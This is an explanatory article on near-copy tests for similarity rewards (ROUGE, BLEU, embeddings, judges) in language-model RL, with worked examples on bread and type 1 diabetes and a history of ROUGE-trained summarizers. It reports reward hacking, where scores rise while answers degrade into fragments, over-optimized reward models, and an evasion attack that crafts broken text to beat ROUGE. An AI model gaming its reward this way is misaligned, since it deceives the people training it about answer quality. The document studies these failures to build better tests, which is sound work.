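# Near-copy tests for similarity-based rewards on long-form answers

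## What a similarity reward is and what a near-copy test asks

A similarity reward scores a language model's answers during training by how closely they resemble a reference answer, which a person or a strong model wrote beforehand. A near-copy test checks whether that score depends on the facts being right. The tester scores copies and paraphrases of the reference, along with versions in which one important fact is false. If the false versions score about as well as the true ones, the reward is measuring wording, and training on it does little to teach the model to get facts right.

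### How a reward trains a model

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to a list of probabilities, so the same question usually gets a different answer each time. Reinforcement learning uses this variety by having the model in training, usually called the policy, write several answers to each question. A reward function gives each answer a numerical score, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

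Many recent projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe GRPO as grouping the answers to one question, subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A further penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from a fixed earlier model.

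Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so after normalization the best answer gets +1.4, the worst gets −1.4 and the middle two get zero. Rewards of 0.93, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.91 would give the same results, because GRPO discards the level of the scores and keeps only their order and relative gaps within the group. A false answer's score of 0.9 is therefore of little use to a tester without the score a true answer to the same question would have received.

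### Why long answers get a reference, and how rewards use it

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running the code. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* that open-ended answers have no such unambiguous target. According to *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the practical obstacle is that people can express a strong answer in so many equally good ways that no fixed rule will cover them all.

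One way around this is to train a separate reward model on human preferences. That requires many human comparisons, and Jiang and colleagues add that such models tend to rely on superficial features of the text, which the policy then learns to exploit. A good example answer is often easier to get. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, argues that nobody can write down the one right reply to an upset person, but relatively strong replies exist and the reward can compare against them. In that project, a reward without a reference began to show reward hacking (the policy's score rising without its answers improving) after about 3,000 training samples. Adding a reference to the same reward delayed this to about 4,000 samples but did not prevent it.

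Similarity rewards come in three families. Word-overlap scores count the words or word sequences that the answer shares with the reference. The best known are ROUGE and BLEU, and both are still in use. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) rewards poetry writing with a blend of 60% single-word overlap and 40% ROUGE-L, a ROUGE variant that counts words appearing in the same order in both texts. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEU alone as the training reward.

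To measure embedding similarity, a neural network turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the reward measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) does this with a 600-million-parameter network to train a model to write explanations like those in its reference set. BERTScore, which Li and colleagues tried as a training reward, makes this comparison word by word.

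A reference-guided judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the new answer and returns a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple version among its baselines, in which the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 and the program rescales it to between 0 and 1.

Developers also combine different families of rewards. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), the policy writes four answers to each clinical question. The reward adds a judge's score to a measure of how much the answer's medical concepts overlap with the reference's, then subtracts a penalty for padding and repetition.

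### Six versions of one answer

The example question is "Why does bread rise?" and the reference answer is "Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The gas collects in small bubbles, and the stretchy gluten around them holds it in." A real long-form answer would be several paragraphs long, but this short one is enough to show the versions. Italics mark the changed words, except in the full rewording, where nearly every word is new.

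| Version | Text | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The reference, word for word | True |
| Light paraphrase | Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and *releases* carbon dioxide. The gas *gathers* in small bubbles, and the *elastic* gluten around them holds it in. | True |
| Matched harmless edit | Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The gas collects in *tiny* bubbles, and the stretchy gluten around them holds it in. | True |
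| One-fact change | Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon *monoxide*. The gas collects in small bubbles, and the stretchy gluten around them holds it in. | One false |
| Full rewording | A loaf swells when yeast eats its sugar and produces carbon dioxide, since an elastic web of gluten traps that gas as tiny pockets. | True |
| Reworded one-fact change | A loaf swells when yeast eats its sugar and produces carbon *monoxide*, since an elastic web of gluten traps that gas as tiny pockets. | One false |

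The gas is a key fact here because getting it wrong makes the answer to the question wrong. Not every fact in a reference is key. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) built a related test in which a language model corrupts a correct answer in four steps of rising severity. In their printed example, the question is whom the United States won its independence from. The mildest corruption moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, which is false but leaves the reply to the question intact. Only the most severe corruption changes British rule to Spanish rule. This design suits their purpose of testing whether a score falls steadily as errors accumulate. It would make the results of a near-copy test hard to interpret, because a reward could reasonably deduct little for a wrong date that doesn't affect the answer to the question.

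The full rewording deliberately keeps the words "carbon dioxide" because some things have only one good name, and a rewording that avoids it loses the fact. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) produced rewordings by asking a language model to keep the meaning while overlapping with the original as little as possible. A manual check found 39 of 40 rewordings valid, and the one failure came from a prompt whose only correct response was a specific name, such as a country's.

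### Three comparisons

The tester scores all six versions and asks three questions.

1. Does a false fact cost more than a harmless edit of the same size? (One-fact change against matched harmless edit.)
2. Does a correct rewording beat a false near-copy? (Full rewording against one-fact change.)
3. Among reworded answers, does the correct one beat the false one? (Full rewording against reworded one-fact change.)

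The test includes a harmless edit because almost any similarity reward will fall a little when the text changes at all. Suppose the exact copy scores 1.00 and the version with the carbon monoxide error scores 0.97. If swapping "small" for "tiny" also gives 0.97, the reward is penalizing the change in wording, with no extra penalty for the error.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a related kind of experiment. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and saw a language model switch its answer 14.9% of the time, which looks like gender bias. But when they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, the model switched 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Their remedy was to compare every targeted edit with a harmless one that changes a similar share of the text. They studied a model's answers rather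 than a reward's scores, but the same reasoning applies.

Comparing a correct rewording with a false near-copy is a much harder test. The carbon monoxide version shares 29 of its 30 words with the reference, while the full rewording shares only 6 of its 24. Any reward that relies on wording will get this pair wrong. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the equivalent failure in embeddings "lexical influence", in which the network places a text closer to a distractor that shares its words than to a paraphrase that shares its meaning.

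*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) built 8,327 triplets, each with an original text, a near-copy with one fact changed, and a faithful rewrite. In one near-copy, charged particles move outside a beryllium surface instead of a magnesium one. An off-the-shelf embedding model rated the near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of triplets. The model's small size (80 million parameters) limits how far this result generalizes. So does the length of the rewrites, which were about five times as long as the originals and so were penalized for length as well as wording. On average, the rewrites scored 0.22 below the near-copies in the longest quarter, and still 0.12 below in the shortest.

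### Rewarding copying and missing errors

A reward that scores a false near-copy above a correct rewording may still be able to detect errors. The result has two possible causes, which are easy to confuse.

A reward could give the exact copy 1.0, the one-fact change 0.8, the full rewording 0.5 and the reworded one-fact change 0.3. This reward responds to the error, since the false fact lowers the score by 0.2 in either wording. But it also rewards copying. New wording lowers the score by 0.5, more than the false fact does, so the false near-copy (0.8) scores well above the correct rewording (0.5). Another reward that gives all four versions 0.9 doesn't favor copying at all, but it misses the error completely.

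These two faults need different fixes and affect training differently. A reward that favours copying still scores a true answer above a false one when their wording is similar, so training pushes toward the truth, but also toward the reference's phrasing, which is unintended. Under the flat reward, if the answers in a GRPO group differ only in that fact, they all get the same score and the update is zero. A reward can have both faults. Plain word overlap probably does, since it can't distinguish a false word from a correct word that isn't in the reference.

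The tester measures the effects of wording and error separately. The exact copy and the full rewording are both true, so the gap between their rewards shows how much reward is lost to new wording. Comparing the near-copy that contains the error with the harmless edit, and comparing the two reworded answers with each other, shows how much is lost to the error, because the wording is nearly the same within each pair.

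### Why the two reworded answers matter most

Of the three comparisons, the one between a correct and a false rewording is closest to what happens in training, because the policy normally does not see the reference. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, have the policy write 16 answers from the prompt alone, and only the scoring step uses the reference. Since the policy has no text to copy, it writes both its true and false answers in its own words.

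In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared the results with reference answers the models had not seen. The average score on BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts single words, ranged from 0.57% to 7.58% depending on the model. Scores would probably be higher in other settings, for three reasons. The references were machine summaries of other people's replies. The questions often invited opinion, and answers to such questions vary more than answers to factual ones. The instructions also limited the models to fewer than 50 words, and BLEU penalises answers that are shorter than the reference.

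Even then they are not near-copies. Chang and colleagues print two model answers to a question about the world's population in 2000. On BLEU, where an exact copy scores 1, the answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion scores 0.18 and the one with the wrong figure scores 0.10. The reward ranks the two correctly, but partly because the better answer also had the language headings that the prompt called for.

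This doesn't always happen, because correct answers also differ from each other. Suppose the policy writes four answers about bread, none close to the reference. Three are correct and score 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22, differing only because of chance variation in phrasing. The fourth wrongly says carbon monoxide and scores 0.25. After GRPO's adjustment, the false answer stands at about −0.3 and the lowest-scoring correct one at about −1.3, so training pushes down a true answer five times as hard as a false one. The reward may penalize the error, but too little to matter beside the ordinary variation among correct answers. A tester therefore needs several rewordings of each answer, because a single pair in the right order is weak evidence.

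Near-copies are still relevant. Rewarding similarity to the reference's phrasing may draw the policy toward that phrasing over many updates, so answers late in training could be closer to the reference than early ones. The reference text may also have been in the policy's original training data. And some methods add the reference to the group themselves. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) adds it to the policy's own answers before computing the average, to raise the average that those answers have to beat. That paper uses a different kind of reward, computed token by token, but with a similarity reward in its place, every group would contain an exact copy with the top score.

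## What happened when summarizers were trained on ROUGE

Summarization was one of the first uses of similarity rewards. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) noted in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that ROUGE had become the most common reward for training summarizers with reinforcement learning. ROUGE scores rose as intended, but human readers often liked the summaries less, and in the best-known case the text was no longer fluent. The near-copy test doesn't cover that failure, because all six versions of the bread answer are fluent English.

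### How the 2017 model learned from ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a neural network to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reference for each article was the set of short highlights the news site published with it. The dataset had about 287,000 articles for training and 11,490 for testing, and the references averaged only 53 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

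Paulus and colleagues first trained the network with ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability it assigns to each next word of the reference, given the reference words before it. They saw two problems with stopping there. During training the network always continues from a correct beginning, so it isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. The method also treats the reference's exact wording as the only right answer, although an article has many good summaries.

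So they continued with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. Their algorithm, self-critical policy gradient, has the network write two summaries of each article. It produces one by random sampling and the other greedily, taking the most probable word at every step. The program scores both against the reference and then minimizes this quantity:

loss = (reward of greedy summary − reward of sampled summary) × log-probability of sampled summary

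If the sampled summary scores 0.45 and the greedy one 0.40, the bracket is −0.05, so lowering the loss makes the sampled summary more probable. If the sampled summary scores only 0.35, the bracket is +0.05 and training makes that summary less probable. The greedy summary's score serves as the baseline, as the group average does in GRPO.

The log-probability is a sum over all the words in the summary, and the same bracketed score difference multiplies every term. No term in the loss depends on readability, so if a summary has two good sentences followed by unreadable text and still outscores the greedy summary, training reinforces all of it.

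Paulus and colleagues trained a third model on a mix of the two losses, with a weight of 0.9984 on the reinforcement loss and 0.0016 on the supervised loss. The weights are so unequal because they also correct for the different sizes of the two losses.

### Higher scores, worse prose

For 100 of the test articles, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). They didn't know which model wrote each summary. In the table, ROUGE-1 measures shared single words and ROUGE-2 measures shared pairs of adjacent words, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

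| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Pure reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1 by almost three points and lowered readability by more than two and a half points. The mixed model kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain, and people rated it highest on both questions. But its lead over the supervised model is small, and the paper reports no significance test. It is therefore safer to conclude that mixing in the supervised loss prevented the damage than that ROUGE made the summaries better.

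In one printed example, the article is about Jenson Button, a Formula One driver who missed a race in Bahrain because of a fault in his car. The pure reinforcement model's summary starts with two sentences taken almost directly from the article. Later sentences lose their subjects and objects, and the summary ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, higher than the supervised model's summary (41.58) and the mixed model's (44.00). Short, cut-off sentences near the end were the most common readability problem in the pure reinforcement summaries.

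The readable summaries of this article also contain mistakes. The supervised model's summary places Button in Azerbaijan, but the reference only mentions that Formula One will start racing there next season. The mixed model's summary describes him as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which garbles a passage about two other drivers, Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg. Nobody rated the summaries for factual accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether training on ROUGE made false statements more or less common.

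Paulus and colleagues had expected the supervised loss to help because it trains the network as a language model, to predict each word from the words before it. Reference summaries rarely contain a lone "And." between two full stops, so training on them makes such a fragment less probable even where it would raise the ROUGE score. The ratings fit this explanation. Other researchers also combined the supervised and reinforcement losses, and *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (2018) cites the unreadable summaries from pure reinforcement learning as its reason for doing so.

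GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier model probably gives similar protection, since the earlier model already writes fluently. The 2017 run that used only reinforcement learning had no such penalty in its loss.

Changing the ROUGE variant didn't solve the problem either. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

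### Two follow-ups in 2019

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, used the ROUGE-L reward on a different summarization network and saw an even larger drop in readability. They had three English speakers rate summaries of 50 articles. Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, while relevance fell only from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries tended to start reasonably and then drift into meaningless text, as the Button summary did.

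Scialom and colleagues describe all their reinforcement runs as mixed, but they give the mixing weight only for the runs with other rewards, so it is unclear how much supervised loss the ROUGE run included. If it used the 2017 mixture, that mixture is not a dependable safeguard.

They also measured something closer to factual content. Their program blanks out a name in a sentence from the article or the reference, and a question-answering model fills the blank using only the summary. One score measures how well the model's answer matches the correct one, and the other is based on the probability it gives to the correct answer. After training on ROUGE-L, the answer-match score fell from 14.91 to 13.64 and the probability score fell from 40.12 to 37.90.

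The summaries became less useful for answering questions while their ROUGE-L scores rose. Some of the drop could come from the broken prose rather than from lost facts, because a question-answering model trained on normal English may fail on fragments even when they contain the right name.

Scialom and colleagues then trained on blends of ROUGE-L and the two question-answering scores. Readability was 7.07 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 5.94 with equal weights, but only to 6.96 with weights fitted to human ratings, which gave ROUGE-L a smaller share. Both blends improved relevance.

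In this experiment, ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30 while ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose, so anyone watching it would have noticed a problem without hiring raters. But ROUGE-2 had risen in the 2017 pure reinforcement run, so a stable ROUGE-2 is not evidence that the prose is fine.

Böhm and colleagues tested ROUGE as a reward in a system where it had little opportunity to damage the prose, because reinforcement learning trains only the network that picks sentences from the article, not the second network that rewrites them. They compared the system's original ROUGE-based reward with a reward model trained on human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The reward model reads the article and the summary and needs no reference summary.

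Three people compared the two systems' summaries of 20 articles. The learned reward's summaries averaged 2.20 on a three-point scale, against 1.75 for the ROUGE reward's, and were rated higher on 75% of the articles, against 15%. The learned reward's summaries had a lower ROUGE-1 score, at 39.2 against 40.9. Six of the ROUGE reward's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned reward's. Twenty articles is a small sample, but the difference was statistically significant, and it suggests that training on ROUGE can lead a system to select worse content even when the system can't produce fragments.

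Böhm and colleagues trace the problem to the difference between ranking systems and ranking individual summaries. Averaged over many articles, ROUGE scores are reasonably good for identifying the better of two summarizers. A reward must rank several summaries of the same article, which is harder. On the 2,500 rated summaries, five for each of 500 articles, ROUGE-L's rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. BLEU on sequences of up to four words and the similarity of BERT embeddings were hardly better, both at 0.31, while the learned reward reached 0.51.

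One of their system's errors is a one-fact change that occurred naturally. An article reports that the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, arrived late for a workout. The generated summary attributes the promise to Mayweather. The error probably came from the rewriting network, which wasn't trained with either reward, so the experiment can't show whether either reward would have discouraged it.

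### Choosing the best of 2,048 summaries

A training run can go wrong because the reward is flawed or because the training was unstable. Best-of-N, a simpler procedure, rules out the second cause by leaving the model unchanged. The model writes N answers, the reward scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising N selects more strongly for high reward.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used ROUGE to select summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they drew N summaries, up to 2,048, from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. They kept the summary that scored highest under either ROUGE or one of three reward models trained on human comparisons, and human labelers judged its quality. Under ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than under any of the reward models, and it fell much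 faster after the peak.

All the candidates came from a model that already wrote fluent summaries, so few probably looked like the end of the Button summary. Selecting by ROUGE still gave poor results. This fits what Böhm and colleagues found, though the labelers gave only overall preferences, so we can't tell whether the selected summaries had wrong facts, missing points or clumsy writing.

Even N = 2,048 is mild optimization compared with training. Stiennon and colleagues measure the distance from the original model with KL divergence, which for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6.6 for 2,048 samples. Their final policies trained with reinforcement learning reached KL divergences of 14 and 18.

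Learned rewards could also be over-optimized. As Stiennon and colleagues trained policies harder against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The advantage of reward models over ROUGE was that they could be optimized further before the summaries got worse.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. On pairs of summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, agreement dropped to about 50%, no better than chance. A tester who checks a reward only on the starting model's answers may therefore overrate it.

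The problem persists in more recent language models. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and a ROUGE-L reward, on tasks whose answers average 185 words, and had GPT-4 grade the results from 1 to 5. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 3.59 before training to 3.37 after, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 3.21 to 2.62.

The references may partly explain this result, since supervised training on them produced even lower grades, 2.59 and 2.57. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model's grade rose to 3.98 when Li and colleagues trained it with their own small scoring network, which compares answers with the same references. The result also doesn't hold for every word-overlap reward, since Chang and colleagues had much more success with BLEU in the same year.

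### Edited summaries, an early relative of the near-copy test

Stiennon and colleagues also checked their reward models on pairs of summaries that differed in one controlled way. For some pairs, labelers improved a summary with minimal edits. For others, the worse version reversed people's roles, shuffled the sentences or added something pointless. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the better version higher. The numbers come from the paper's appendix; the main text gives slightly lower figures for the labelers' edits and the reversed roles.

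| Better version | Worse version | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary after a labeler's improvement | Same summary before the edit | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| Original summary | Roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

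Reversing the roles is the closest of these edits to changing a single fact. If a summary says that a woman left her boyfriend, the reversed version says that he left her, in nearly the same words. Both reward models preferred the original almost every time. But the test had no matched harmless edit, so awkward phrasing in the reversed versions may explain some of that preference. The test also had no reworded pairs.

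On average, the larger reward model came close to human evaluators, who preferred the labelers' improvements 85.6% of the time. It did worse when the improvement shortened the summary, choosing the edited version 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for humans. Correcting a single word could also lower the reward. In a summary about a friend smashing the writer's phone, the reward fell by 0.64 when a labeler corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone".

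The results on form were much less consistent than those on roles. The 6.7B model detected reversed roles 97.4% of the time but was close to chance on a title repeated twice. The 1.3B model scored the reference higher with the pointless question added in about two-thirds of cases. That comparison used only posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't normally ask for advice. A reward can evidently detect changes in meaning well and still miss obvious faults in the writing. Stiennon and colleagues add that ROUGE is largely insensitive to shuffled sentences.

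### Adding an unreadable version

The 2017 failure was in the prose, so a test made up only of fact changes would have missed it. For example, a crude reward for the bread question could give 1 to any answer containing the words "carbon dioxide" and 0 to any other. This reward would pass all three comparisons in the near-copy test, because the carbon monoxide error lowers the score by a full point, the harmless edit doesn't change it, and the correct rewording scores higher than both false versions. But it would also give full marks to an incoherent answer like "Carbon dioxide. And. In."

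The test set therefore needs a seventh version, an unreadable text that shares most of its words with the reference. For the bread answer it could be:

*Bread rises because yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. The gas collects in. Small bubbles. And the. Stretchy gluten. Around. It. In.*

All 28 of these words appear in the reference, in the same order. The light paraphrase shares 26 of its 29 words with the reference, and the full rewording shares far fewer. A reward that mainly counts shared words will probably score the broken text higher than both, although any reader would prefer either of them.

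Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system that deliberately produces broken sentences with many of the words a reference is likely to contain, and tested it on CNN and Daily Mail articles. In one example its output scored 56.84 on ROUGE-1, while a good summary of the same article scored 55.45. Over the whole test set, two versions scored 46.71 and 48.18, while the best real summarizer in the comparison scored 46.67. They also scored higher on ROUGE-L, but not on ROUGE-2.

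The tester should keep the opening intact and break up the end, because the summaries of 2017 and 2019 broke down at the end. In an answer of several paragraphs, the tester should leave the first ones alone and turn the last into fragments. The broken version should be about as long as the reference, or it might score low only because of its length. It should also keep the key fact, as the bread example does in its first sentence, so that a missing fact can't explain a low score. With almost no extra work, the tester can also make one version that repeats a sentence and another that stops halfway through a sentence.

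The broken text should be compared with the two correct paraphrases. Comparing it with the exact copy shows little, because almost any similarity reward will score the exact copy highest. If the broken text outscores the light paraphrase, the reward gives more credit for the reference's words than for readable English.

That result means the reward itself offers no protection against fragments, though a supervised loss or a drift penalty may still keep the policy from producing them. The tester should report this result separately from the results on facts, because an average of the two could hide a complete failure on one of them.

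## Writing the test answers: copies, paraphrases and one-fact changes

The two-sentence bread answer is easy to edit because each fact appears only once. Longer references are harder to edit because a key fact may come up in several sentences, and changing it in one place can make another sentence false or nonsensical. The following 103-word reference answers the question "What causes type 1 diabetes?"

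> Type 1 diabetes begins when the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Insulin lets sugar pass from the blood into the body's cells. Without it, sugar builds up in the blood while the cells run short of fuel, which causes thirst, tiredness and weight loss. Doctors do not know exactly what sets off the attack, but eating too much sugar does not cause it. People manage the disease by taking insulin every day and checking their blood sugar often. Before 1922, when doctors in Toronto first treated a patient with insulin, most people with the disease soon died.

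Turning this into a test item, meaning one reference with all its versions, takes five steps.

1. Draw references at random from the reward's own training data.
2. Mark the key facts in each reference.
3. Choose one key fact and a false replacement for it.
4. Write the six versions, keeping length and format the same.
5. Check every version before scoring any of them.

### Drawing the references

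There is good reason to build the test from the reward's own references instead of reusing an existing test set, because a score that works on one kind of text may work less well on another. In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) damaged sentences automatically, for instance by deleting a random word. They then measured how often each automatic metric scored the original above the damaged version, which is the same quantity as pair accuracy in a near-copy test. For every translation metric they tried, this accuracy differed significantly depending on which translation system had produced the sentences, and the ranking of the metrics changed too. They did not study long answers or factual errors, so the effect could be smaller or larger in a near-copy test.

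Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches whose long answers mostly come from Wikipedia, and kept only answers of 250 to 700 characters. That is a sensible choice for comparing metrics in general but would be a poor one for testing a reward that will score page-long medical advice.

Some references will be unusable because they give opinions or contain no checkable fact. The tester should replace these and record how many there were. If the tester had to replace 60 of the first 100, the verdict applies only to the factual part of the training data.

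The references also need checking for errors, since a "false" version of a wrong reference may be the correct answer. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked people to write false versions of news summaries, each with a single error. The researchers avoided one well-known dataset because its reference summaries often contained claims that the articles did not support.

### Marking the key facts

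The tester splits the reference into single statements and marks each one that would make the answer to the question wrong if it alone were false. It helps if two people do this separately and keep only the statements they both marked.

The diabetes answer has four key facts: the immune system does the damage, the cells it destroys are in the pancreas, those cells make insulin, and eating too much sugar is not the cause. The symptoms, the daily treatment and the events of 1922 are not key for this question. If the question were "When did doctors first treat a patient with insulin?", the date would be key instead of the pancreas.

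The tester should also note how often each key fact appears. The word "insulin" appears four times, and replacing it with another hormone would falsify the history as well as the cause. "Pancreas" appears once and no other sentence depends on it, so it is the easiest fact to change on its own.

### Choosing what to change

Seven kinds of edit cover most of the ways a fact can be wrong. The table shows each one applied to the diabetes answer.

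| Kind of edit | Change | Usable for this question? |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Type 1" to "Type 2" | No. The answer would be about a different disease. |
| Date | "1922" to "1952" | No. The date is not key. |
| Name | "pancreas" to "liver" | Yes. |
| Negation | "does not cause it" to "does cause it" | Doubtful. The same sentence begins with doctors not knowing the exact cause. |
| Swapped roles | Sugar passes from the cells into the blood | No. The next sentence contradicts it. |
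| Cause | "the immune system" to "a virus" | No. Researchers suspect that viruses help set off the disease. |
| Unit | "every day" to "every month" | No. The question is not about treatment. |

Only one of the seven edits is clean. A test set should still include every kind, because a reward may penalize wrong names but not reversed roles. The tester therefore has to find other references for the other six. For example, a question about how long a drug stays in the body allows a change of number or unit.

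An error can also be harder to detect when the false word already appears elsewhere in the text. Ma and colleagues sorted errors partly by this, and nearly all of the 12 automatic metrics they tested were worse at detecting errors that reused words than errors that brought in new ones. For example, one worker changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million, and the article already gave 250 as the weight in kilograms. Swapped roles are the extreme case in a near-copy test, because the true and false versions can contain exactly the same words in a different order.

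In a one-fact change, the replacement should be the same kind of thing as the original, such as another organ for an organ. If the changed answer located the insulin-making cells in Toronto, a reward could score it lower for being absurd, even if the same reward would not penalize a wrong organ.

Errors should also fall in different places across the test set, since a test with every error in the first sentence can't show whether a reward misses errors in the fifth paragraph. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) includes 7,200 pairs built to study this. The errors are at random points in answers of different lengths, while the type of error and the content of the answers stay consistent.

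### The six versions of the diabetes answer

The exact copy needs no work. The one-fact change and the matched harmless edit each alter one word in the first sentence and leave the other five sentences unchanged.

> One-fact change: Type 1 diabetes begins when the immune system destroys the cells in the *liver* that make insulin.

> Matched harmless edit: Type 1 diabetes begins when the immune system *kills* the cells in the pancreas that make insulin.

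Both edits are in the same sentence, and each swaps a single word for one that appears nowhere else in the reference. They aren't perfectly matched, because one replaces a noun and the other a verb, and some rewards may treat these differently. Over many items, the tester can vary the kind of word each edit replaces so that these differences roughly cancel out.

The light paraphrase changes ten of the 103 words.

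> Type 1 diabetes *starts* when the immune system *kills* the cells in the pancreas that *produce* insulin. Insulin lets sugar *move* from the blood into the body's cells. Without it, sugar builds up in the blood while the cells run *low on* fuel, which causes thirst, *fatigue* and weight loss. Doctors do not know exactly what sets off the attack, but eating too much sugar does not cause it. People *control* the disease by taking insulin *each* day and checking their blood sugar *regularly*. Before 1922, when doctors in Toronto first treated a patient with insulin, most people with the disease soon died.

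The full rewording keeps every fact but shares only 31 of its 103 words with the reference, and seven of those are "the".

> In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the part of the pancreas that produces insulin. Tissues throughout the body need insulin to take glucose from the blood. When insulin runs out, glucose builds up in the blood and tissues starve, leaving a person thirsty, exhausted and thinner. Nobody knows what triggers the disease, but sugary diets don't cause it. Patients manage it with daily insulin and frequent glucose tests. Before Toronto physicians first treated a patient with insulin in 1922, the diagnosis usually meant a quick death.

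The reworded one-fact change is the same text with one word replaced in the second sentence.

> It attacks the *liver* and wipes out the part that produces insulin.

Every version is 103 words long and forms a single paragraph. The lengths don't have to match exactly, but large differences can spoil an item. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which tests language-model judges, uses writing instructions that specify two to five sentences for a correct long answer and exactly one for a false one. If a near-copy test used such pairs, a reward that simply preferred longer answers would appear to detect errors. Headings, bullet points and bold type should also be consistent across versions, so if the reference has a list of four points, every version should have one too.

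The test set should also include the unreadable version that guards against a repeat of the 2017 failure, and several more full paraphrases, each paired with an otherwise identical version that gets one fact wrong.

### Rules, people or language models

Fixed rules are the easiest way to produce edits. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) presents 34 of them for testing automatic scores of generated text. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, name and so on, then replaces the words that the rule targets. It takes replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, or from a language model that fills in a blanked-out word. One rule changes a cricketer's birth year from 1990 to 1950. Others replace a person's name, insert "not" into a weather forecast, or swap the nouns in a description of a man standing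 in front of a tree.

Sai and colleagues also wrote rules for edits that should leave the score unchanged. These replace a word with a synonym ("delicious" with "tasty"), contract "we are" to "we're", or write "2 hours" as "two hours". The rules are a convenient way to make harmless edits, but the tester still has to match the number of words to that of the false version.

The main weakness of rules is that they don't take the question into account. On the diabetes answer, rules for numbers, dates and place names would change "Type 1", "1922" and "Toronto", and none of those edits gives a usable item. Rules also fail to apply to many texts. A name rule does nothing to a sentence without names, so Sai and colleagues kept only the sentences that their rules had changed. A synonym rule can also pick the wrong sense of a word, for example by replacing "cells" in a sentence about the pancreas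 with a word for prison cells.

Sai and colleagues asked 15 computer science graduates to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each kind of edit altered the meaning. When they split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But each rating applies to an editing rule as a whole, so the ratings don't show which individual sentences came out wrong. A tester can have people rate single items on the same scale, then keep harmless edits rated near 0 and false ones rated near 10.

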